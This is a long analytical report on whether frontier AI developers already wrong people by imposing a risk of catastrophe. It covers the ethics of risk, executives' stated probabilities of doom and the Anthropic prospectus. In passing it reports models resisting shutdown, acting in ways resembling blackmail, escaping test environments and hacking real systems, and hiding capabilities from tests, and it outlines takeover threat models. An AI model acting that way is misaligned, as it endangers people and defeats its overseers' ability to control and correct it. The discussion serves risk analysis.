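# Whether frontier AI development already wrongs the world's population

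## Harm, wrong and risk: what the question asks

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Some of the people who lead them have said publicly that AI might one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Either outcome counts here as a catastrophe. The question is whether, by continuing to build these systems, the companies already wrong the people now alive, even if no catastrophe ever happens. It belongs to the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts that might or might not hurt someone.

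The mathematician Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a taxi driver who asks a passenger, travelling with two close relatives, whether to try jumping the gap in a rising canal bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5, and draws three contrasts. The taxi's risk is known to be 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for AI. The stakes with AI are far larger, both in the possible benefits and in the eight billion lives that could be lost. Finally, the driver asks the passenger, whereas Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives are at stake.

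Häggström thinks all this calls for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. Not knowing the probability could count for or against restraint, since an unknown risk might be tiny, and the benefits of AI grow along with the stakes. The failure to ask is harder to excuse. Suppose the driver jumps without saying anything and lands safely, so that nobody is hurt and everyone arrives five minutes early. Many passengers would still feel that he had done something to them, and would want to hear from him about it. The charge against AI developers is that they are in the driver's position during the jump, when he has already imposed the risk and nobody knows how it will turn out.

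### Harm, wronging and risk imposition

Harm, in a common philosophical sense, is a setback to a person's interests. Placani and Broadhead note in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* that critics find "interests" about as unclear as "harm". That lack of clarity matters little when the harm in question is the death of everyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be. Here, "risk" means a chance of harm, and "risk imposition" means an act that raises someone else's chance of being harmed. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a person who throws a brick off a high building without checking that nobody is underneath. Even if he aims at no one and hits no one, he has imposed a risk on people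 he does not know.

To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to that person in particular, which gives them a complaint that bystanders lack. Katz's *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem* gives the example of an erratic driver who hits and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian, unlike the onlookers, has standing to resent the driver, demand an apology and sue for compensation.

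Harm and wronging can each occur without the other. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, imagines a man, Ali, who sets up an explosion in a quarry. In one version, nobody ever passes through the quarry, but a freak storm carries in a paraglider from miles away, and the blast injures them. Ali has harmed the paraglider but wronged nobody. In another version, hikers often cross the quarry and Ali has put up no fence. A hiker named Bea walks into mortal danger and avoids the explosion only by luck. Slavny, who has argued elsewhere that exposing people to a risk can be wrong in itself, counts Ali as at fault in relation to Bea, even though Ali could not have said who would come, or how many.

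American law contains a similar idea. Lewinsohn's *‘I Didn’t Know It Was You’* quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who held in a 1928 case that speeding recklessly through a crowded street is wrongful in relation to the other travellers, whatever the outcome. If that is right, eight billion unharmed strangers could in principle each have a complaint against the same company. It is hard to say when exposure to risk is enough by itself to ground such a complaint, and theories of risk disagree about it.

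### Three verdicts on one act

Whether an act is impermissible, whether it wrongs particular people, and whether it leaves the agent owing them something are separate questions, though people often conflate them. A slightly extended example from Jonker's *In Defense of Directed Duties* shows the difference. A man promises to help his friend Stephanie move house. If he stays in bed instead, he acts impermissibly, he wrongs Stephanie but not her neighbours, and he owes her an apology and perhaps a day's work. If he sets out but finds a cyclist bleeding in the road and drives her to hospital, he acts permissibly, and most people would say that he does not wrong Stephanie, but he still owes her a phone call and probably an offer to carry boxes next weekend. If he helps Stephanie move and then dumps an old mattress in the woods on the way home, he acts impermissibly, but Stephanie has no complaint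 about it, and perhaps nobody in particular does.

Repair is what a wrongdoer owes the wronged person afterwards. It can mean stopping, acknowledging the wrong, restoring what was lost or paying for it. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* holds that the person who was owed the duty is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. If an act wrongs no one in particular, there is no such person to receive apology or redress.

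Häggström concludes that the leading companies' conduct is "morally impermissible". That could be true even if the conduct wronged no living person, for instance if the only objection were the total value that a catastrophe would destroy. He comes closer to claiming that people are wronged when he writes that going ahead without democratic consent seems "an injustice against all of us", but there he is referring to the upheaval that AI would bring even if it went well.

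Exposing someone to a risk does not always create a duty to compensate them. Lewinsohn contrasts two things a person might do to save his own life. If he deliberately destroys $10 worth of someone's property, he must repay it, however reasonable he was. If he exposes someone to a 10% chance of death, the law might deem that reasonable, and he would then owe nothing even if the other person died. In this branch of the law at least, liability for imposing a risk depends almost entirely on whether the exposure was justified.

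### Before and after the outcome

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism shows the difference between judging ex ante and judging ex post. Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject forbid it. In the case, Bob lives in a large city and gains a great deal from cars, his own and other people's. One morning he is walking his dog when a driver who has done nothing wrong kills him. Ex ante, given his prospects before anyone knew the outcome, Bob had good reason to accept a city with cars. Ex post, given what actually happened to him, he would have been better off if the city had banned driving.

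If frontier AI development wrongs people even when no catastrophe follows, their complaint must be ex ante, based on the risk they faced rather than on what happened to them. People who live out their lives unharmed have no ex post complaint about being killed, and if everyone dies, nobody is left to complain.

The chance of an outcome can be relative to the facts (how likely it really is, given how the world works), to the evidence people have, or to what the agent believes. These can differ widely. An act may be safe given the facts but risky given the evidence, and the agent may believe the risk is of any size.

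Häggström gives the example of the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some Manhattan Project physicists had worried beforehand that the detonation might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so the risk was in fact zero, though it was above zero on the evidence available at the time. Someone who judges complaints by the facts would say that the test exposed nobody to this risk, while someone who judges them by the evidence could say that it exposed everyone alive.

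The choice between these standards is still disputed. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends the standard based on the facts, which discounts people's complaints by objective risk rather than by the risk as it appears to those who must decide. The negligence rule that Lewinsohn finds in Cardozo relies on the evidence available to the agent. A charge against AI developers in 2026 more or less has to do the same, because nobody yet has the facts.

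### Who is exposed, and to what

The question covers everyone now alive, whether or not they have ever used an AI system, because an extinction would kill users and non-users alike. It excludes people not yet born, though there might be vast numbers of them. Whether anyone can wrong a person who would never have existed without the act is a separate puzzle, and the main subject of Katz's paper. Häggström, too, has come to regard future generations as an impractical detour when the threat may fall on people living now. The question also excludes harms that AI has already done, such as through fraud or lost work. Some of them may be wrongs, but on grounds other than exposure to catastrophe.

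Häggström sets out the reasoning behind the fear of catastrophe. It is possible to build a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Evolution is unlikely to have reached the upper limit of intelligence with humans, and thinking appears to be a kind of information processing that chips can do as well as brains. Such a system may also arrive soon, particularly if AI takes over AI research and each generation speeds up the development of the next.

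The system's goals may conflict with human interests, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, which sets it against people who might switch it off or who need the same resources. The alignment problem is the task of giving AI systems goals that fit human values. If developers build a superintelligence before they solve this problem, humans may lose the resulting conflict.

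Häggström adds that experimenters have found seriously misaligned behaviour in current systems despite their developers' efforts to remove it. He does not think the lack of a robot body offers much protection, since AI agents can use the internet and could persuade or hire people to do the physical work.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports no scientific consensus on the probability of catastrophe, though many experts call it more than trivial. Most of those who give the warning say that the risk is unclear and therefore can't be dismissed, rather than that catastrophe is likely.

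### The charge, step by step

Put as an argument, the charge runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI developers believe that the kind of AI they are building carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. What they are doing now imposes that risk on the people now alive.
3. Those people have not accepted it.
4. Nothing else justifies imposing it.
5. So the developers are wronging those people now.

"Substantial" has to mean something like large enough that a person would ordinarily expect a say in the matter. The taxi's 1% would qualify.

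The step from the premises to the conclusion relies on the moral principle that anyone who knowingly imposes a substantial risk of grave harm on people who have not accepted it, with no other justification, breaches a duty owed to each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk offers a similar principle, that each person has a "prima facie" right not to be exposed to such risks through the actions of others. "Prima facie" means that other considerations can override the right. They often must, because otherwise it would be wrong to drive through a town. The charge therefore needs premise 4, since it is not enough to show that developers have raised someone's chance of dying.

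The charge depends on both premise 1, which concerns what developers believe, and premise 2, which concerns what they do to other people. If developers believed in a danger that the evidence did not support at all, they would be acting badly by their own standards but exposing others to little risk. If the evidence did support the danger and they had never noticed it, the complaint would be that they were negligent in not believing it. Someone who has publicly given a probability of catastrophe cannot claim never to have considered the danger.

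Some critics deny premise 2, arguing that a rival would build the same systems anyway or that no single company's work makes much difference. Others deny premise 3, arguing that people consent by using the products or through the governments that permit the work.

Critics object to Premise 4 in two ways. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that driving to work risks running somebody over and that a conversation may pass on the flu, so a raised risk of death to others cannot by itself be "the end of the argument". On this view, if the risk to each person is small enough, developers need no more permission than motorists do. Other critics accept that the risk may be large but argue that the expected benefits of AI to the people it endangers justify that risk. Both groups can grant that developers are exposing people to risk without their consent, but they dispute whether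 consent was required.

The reply that the estimates are unsettled first challenges premise 1. A figure an executive gives in an interview may be a guess with too little behind it to count as a belief that the risk is substantial. If the evidence supports no figure, premise 2 is also doubtful, because nobody can say how much risk anyone is imposing. But Häggström argues that because the risk is uncertain, developers must show that it is small before they deploy a system.

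## What AI developers have said about the chance of catastrophe

The charge begins with what developers believe, and their statements are the most direct public evidence of those beliefs. Since 2023, several people who lead, work for or help govern frontier AI developers have publicly stated a probability of catastrophe. Journalists often call this a person's "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control. Two people who both answer "10%" may have different events and periods in mind, and may assume different things about what the companies will do in the meantime.

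### From a shared warning to numbers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement included no probability or date. The comparison with nuclear war suggests that they did not think the risk negligible, but even a very small chance of extinction might deserve priority, given how much would be lost. The statement is good evidence that the heads of three leading developers took the danger seriously in 2023, but weak evidence of how likely they thought it was.

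Asked in July 2023 whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, Amodei said that things would probably go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023). In another interview that October, he widened the range to between 10% and 25%. He was talking about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether through misuse by people and states or through failures of the AI itself. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives the same range as Amodei's probability that AI "destroys humanity", a narrower and more final event than the one he described.

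By September 2025 Amodei had settled on the top of the range. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer at a Washington conference asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and of their going "really, really well" at 75%. These figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so either "really, really badly" includes many outcomes milder than extinction or Amodei was making a rough split for a live audience. Although the question was about the destruction of humanity, his answer should not be read as a one-in-four chance that everyone dies.

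In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the belief that disaster is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he lists losing control of AI systems among the serious risks, along with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. These views are consistent with putting the chance of catastrophe at 25%.

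Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put his p(doom) as high as 20%, according to Axios. In July 2025, after releasing the model Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He was explaining how he had come to terms with the danger to himself, while the charge that AI development wrongs the world's population concerns the danger to everyone else.

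Google's leaders have been less willing to give figures. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Hassabis told Fridman a few weeks later that he had no number, because a number would imply precision that nobody has, but he called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Yann LeCun, by contrast, put the chance below 0.01% while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping everyone out.

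The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability (at least 10%, with no time limit) of "destroying the entire future of the human species". He also thought that Anthropic had "a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in" human extinction or disempowerment, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Attributing part of the danger to one's own employer is unusual, since most stated probabilities are about AI in general.

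Carlsmith showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it, but he was speaking only for himself. He thought he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person at Anthropic, among both leadership and staff. If he was right, his figure is probably a poor guide to what the company as a whole believed at the time.

### A resignation and a reply

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. The best-known such departure is that of Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

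The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) sets out Coxon's argument in more detail. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers can see the hazards and carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He also claimed that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone*.

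Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had no plans to leave, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His reply matters because Coxon had just resigned in protest and may have overstated what his former colleagues think.

Hubinger switched from "we" to "I" between those two sentences. He attributed the belief that AI could kill everyone to his colleagues, but the belief that the chance is above 10% only to himself. This distinction was lost in a television interview that TPT, a public broadcaster in Minnesota, carried that week, when a reporter who had spoken to Coxon paraphrased Hubinger as saying that "we" think the chance is more than 10%. Hubinger's time frame was also longer than Coxon's, running to 2036 rather than to the end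 of the decade, which was about four years away.

His estimate is still the most precise of those stated, because he specified both an event, the death of every human, and a period. It excludes futures in which AI permanently takes control and keeps some people alive. This report counts those as catastrophes too, so his estimate for catastrophe in this wider sense would presumably be higher.

Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web took this to mean that the company was not on a path to finding a plan. This omits the word "clearly" and so understates Hubinger's uncertainty.

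Others also sounded alarmed that week. Two days before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC a 10% risk of extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate". Hinton left Google in 2023 and works for no developer, so his opinion is evidence of how large the risk is, but much weaker evidence of what developers believe.

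### Paul Christiano's several figures

On the day Hubinger replied to Coxon, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback. Semafor describes him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and be made safe, which makes his recent figures more striking than a lifelong pessimist's would be.

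In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and in a footnote put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these figures stated his subjective beliefs and were meant to show roughly how big he thought the problem was. He did not claim to have a model behind them. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so he must have expected the yearly risk to rise, to an average of about 6% in the second and third years.

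Two months later his estimate was higher. On 10 November he gave the opening Hinton Lecture in Toronto. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so taken literally, his claim would mean that an ordinary Canadian audience faces a lifetime chance of dying through AI of about a quarter or more, at least if all cancers count as one cause.

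*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes two further figures from the same lecture. Christiano said there was "maybe" a "20 percent" chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop his listeners from going about life normally, because of death, enslavement or collateral damage. He also said that developing AI on the fastest trajectory would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover".

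In a podcast published on 16 November, Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of AI taking over within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also said that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions that slowed them down, and that on the current path there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

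Within ten weeks, Christiano gave one-year figures of 4%, 20% and 10%, and also put the odds at a coin flip. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because these estimates cover different events and conditions. The 20% includes collateral damage, which might come from a failed takeover or from serious disruption short of one, so it should be higher than the 10% for takeover alone. The coin flip applies only if developers build as fast and as carelessly as they can. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives it a three-year window. Wilkins presents it as the odds for the next year or so and adds a deadline of "a matter of months" to the remark about the most likely cause of death, but neither of his deadlines appears in the words he quotes.

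The move from 4% to 10% looks like a change of mind, because both estimates cover the same length of time and nearly identical events. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He also cited a finding about Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He stressed on the podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen, not giving the board's views.

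### The figures side by side

| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Period and conditions | In what capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, head of Anthropic, July 2023 | 10% or 20% | AI "will go wrong" | None given | Chief executive giving his own guess |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including through misuse | None given | As above |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | None given | As above |
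| Musk, head of xAI, by 2025 | Up to 20% | "p(doom)" | None given | Chief executive giving his own guess |
| Carlsmith, joining Anthropic, November 2025 | At least 10% | Destruction of humanity's entire future | None given | Himself only |
| Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Above 10% | Death of all humans | Ten years | Himself ("personally") |
| Christiano, OpenAI board, 9 September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year and three years, all things considered | Himself, in a personal statement |
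| Christiano, 10 November 2026 | About 20% | Listeners dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage | One year | Lecturer |
| Christiano, 10 November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | Three years, if developers go as fast as they can | Lecturer |
| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | One year; well above 10% at full speed | Private citizen |

Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates cover different periods, so their percentages can't be compared directly. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to just over 1% a year. Christiano's 10% is for a single year, which makes his estimate of the near-term danger roughly ten times higher, although he is estimating the chance of takeover and Hubinger the chance of extinction. A takeover need not kill everyone. Christiano said in September that if humans permanently lost control of superintelligence, "most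 people could die".

Some speakers, including Amodei, Musk and Carlsmith, gave no period for their figures, which presumably cover the whole future of AI or the time it takes to get through the dangerous stage. That makes it hard to say how much of the risk comes from anything a company did this year, and hard for events to prove the speakers wrong.

### What Anthropic told investors

All the speakers in the table gave their own opinions. Anthropic has also made a statement as a company, in the prospectus it had to prepare before selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, known as an S-1, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters saw a version of the prospectus in September, and Anthropic made it public on 26 October.

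The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the filing's central warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models could show "self-preserving behaviours", including attempts to "resist shutdown" and behaviour "resembling blackmail". It added that developing highly advanced models and finding more uses for them "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". Anthropic thus acknowledges that its present work may be raising a risk, though of harm in general rather than extinction in particular.

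The public version has the same warning, and Nolan notes that Anthropic acknowledges the concern exists even "within our organization". The company adds that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so misaligned models could undermine that work. It says it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are as they get better at concealing their objectives. It also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, to cover.

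In the version of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw, risk factors of all kinds filled roughly 80 of the 261 pages of the main text, against 48 for the description of the business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 of 277 pages on risk factors in its prospectus. These page counts are poor evidence of what the companies believe about catastrophe, because much of Anthropic's list covers ordinary commercial and political trouble, such as its dispute with the Pentagon, and a cautious law firm may write more.

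American securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. Unlike a forecast, this warning does not have to say how likely the danger is, and it usually doesn't. If a registration statement leaves out something important, investors can sue the directors and the banks that underwrite the sale, among others. An unnecessary warning does the company little harm. Lawyers therefore tend to include even remote dangers, and the word "could" in a prospectus can mean a chance of 25% or of one in a million.

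The warning also carries more weight in a legal filing than it would in a social media post. The State of AI, a news site, argued in September that existential risk had for years been an easy subject for Anthropic, because talking about it set the company apart from its rivals, but that a filing would be different, since officers and directors sign it and large banks back it. The filing does seem to give the warning more authority, because it comes from the company after its lawyers and directors considered the wording, and Anthropic could hardly say later that the danger was only the private worry of a few employees. It is less clear that the filing shows sincerity, since the warning also protects the company from its shareholders.

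The individuals who gave numbers were not speaking for their companies, and Anthropic has addressed the risk as a company without giving a number, so there is no corporate estimate. It would be wrong to read Hubinger's 10% into the prospectus or to treat Amodei's 25% as the figure on which Anthropic's board acts.

### How far the statements support the charge

Premise 1 of the charge requires that developers believe the risk is substantial. Their statements show at least that they are aware of the danger. Every figure in the table is also above the 1% risk at which Häggström's taxi passenger would refuse to jump the bridge.

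Courts give more weight to a statement against interest, one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it. A company that presents itself as the careful developer may gain from talk of danger, so a bare estimate of the chance of catastrophe from its staff is not clearly against its interest. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The admission that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence is much harder to explain as marketing, because it undercuts the company's claim to be careful. Christiano's statement that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level is similar, though he had only just joined the board and had less of a record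 to defend.

These figures are personal judgements and do not establish how large the risk is. People dispute whether they are reliable, or even sincere. That several fall between 10% and 25% does not settle the dispute, because the speakers have read one another's work and worked together for years, and their estimates may not be independent.

The evidence that developers believe there is a risk of catastrophe also varies by company. It is strongest for Anthropic, whose prospectus is consistent with what its chief executive and a senior safety researcher have said. For xAI, the evidence is mainly Musk's remarks. For OpenAI, the numerical estimates come from a board member who disclaims any authority to speak for the others, though Altman signed the 2023 statement and Pachocki has written about the stakes. Google's leaders acknowledge a risk but decline to quantify it. A developer whose leaders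 agree with LeCun, or have never commented on the subject, does not satisfy premise 1 as currently worded, so the complaint against it would have to be negligence.

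## Which present acts impose the risk, and whose they are

Most of the stated probabilities are about systems that nobody has built yet, so a developer could accept all of them and still deny having put anyone in danger so far. If developers are already wronging people, some present act of theirs must raise the chance of catastrophe. That act must also be attributable to someone, which is hard to establish when several companies are doing much the same thing.

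### What developers do now

Releasing a model is the most visible act that may impose the risk. It gives the model to millions of people, some of whom will misuse it, and puts it in situations that no tester thought of. Häggström notes that people tend to keep discovering new capabilities in frontier models for months after their release. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it concluded in its technical report that the model could "probably" not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but called for further research into these risks.

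Keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk. Staff have to run a model to test it, and Häggström points out that a sufficiently manipulative model could influence the testers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. These incidents fell far short of extinction, but they show that internal use can be dangerous.

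A company can also keep learning from its strongest model without releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the company's description of it as "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release the model but was not broadly slowing development.

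Training a successor carries a different kind of risk from releasing a model. A new model left unused would hurt nobody, but training will produce the more dangerous systems, and developers increasingly use one model to help build the next. Johnson reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. That precaution would make little sense if only release carried risk.

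Finally, a developer can speed up its rivals. Competitors see what is possible from a more capable model and have a reason to hurry, even if the model behaves perfectly. Carlsmith lists worse race dynamics and shorter timelines among the harms that frontier developers do by default. This contribution is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the rivals would otherwise have gone.

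### While developers can still stop

Suppose the taxi driver accelerates towards the rising bridge but means to brake if the gap looks too wide. If his brakes work and he can see the gap, he has hardly endangered his passengers yet. A developer can similarly argue that it tests each model before building the next, can stop whenever a model looks dangerous, and has imposed no risk until it passes up the last chance to stop.

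Developers sometimes slow down. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei applies the six weeks to pretraining and mentions a pause in releases separately, though Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a release.

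A developer's ability to stop reduces the present risk only to the extent that the developer is likely to stop in time. Leaving rivals aside, suppose that catastrophe is 10% likely if a developer builds superintelligence, and that training this year's model raises the chance that the developer will build it from 60% to 80%. Training the model then raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 8%, even though the developer remains free to stop at any point. That increase alone makes the training a risk imposition.

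A developer can stop in time only if it notices the danger. Häggström doubts that current tests are good enough, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a clever model might hide what it can do. A test that works only on honest models can't show whether a model is honest. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, similarly predicts in *Principles for the AGI Race* that companies will face a series of high-risk decisions, each time "rolling the dice" on whether their system has become dangerous.

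The developer must also be willing to stop, and Anthropic changed its policy on this in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied each level of AI capability to a set of safety measures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap and for risk reports with outside review, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

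Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to binding commitments. Firstpost adds that the company blamed a lack of effective regulation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

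A developer that drops a promise to pause can still pause, as the November delay shows. But the promise would have made stopping more likely when it mattered, so dropping it weakens the argument that developers can still stop.

Commercial pressure also encourages continued development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that on 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale ever. The buyers presumably expect the company to keep building better models. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would, despite its "commercial and institutional momentum".

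Some would therefore say that building momentum itself imposes risk. This seems right, since whatever makes a developer less likely to stop raises the chance that it will continue into danger, but how much it raises that chance is much less clear. Eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced the six-week delay. This is some evidence that the new shareholders had not taken away the company's freedom to slow down, though a six-week delay is far short of abandoning development.

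A developer that stops its own work can't make its rivals stop, and it can't take back what they have learned from it or the investment its success has attracted to the field.

### One model and the whole programme

Developers' published assessments of catastrophic risk cover models that already exist. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, assessed the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged that risk "very low but not negligible". The report left out people deliberately using the model to do harm. Anthropic's effect on its rivals also fell outside the report's definition of the risk, because it is not an action of the model.

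Six months later, in its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and it repeated the change in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

Outside reviewers have not always accepted the reasoning. Anthropic's February report rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support this rating, though the risk may still have been very low.

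A company can consistently call the risk from its current models low while its chief executive puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%, because its reports cover the models it has and the 25% covers everything that AI may become. Small risks can also add up to a large one. Häggström makes this point about the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2% for continued development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each release, such as GPT-5, GPT-6, and every new Claude and Gemini. After "a few dozen releases", he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

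The arithmetic is simple. If each release has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, given that no earlier one has, the chance of getting through one release safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2%, the total risk is 49.7% after 34 releases and passes 50% at the 35th. If five companies each made seven of these releases, each company could calculate that its own releases carried a total risk of about 13%, while the world's population faced a risk of more than 50%.

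Judging each model to be low-risk can be consistent with the stated probabilities. By the formula, 35 equally risky releases produce a total risk of 10% if each carries a risk of about 0.3%, which a company might in good faith call low.

The formula assumes that p stays the same, but p may change. If the first release carried a 2% risk and developers learned enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total would never reach 4%. If the only danger were a 2% chance that every model shared a flaw, the total would remain 2%. The risk might also grow as models become more capable, in which case the total would pass 50% sooner.

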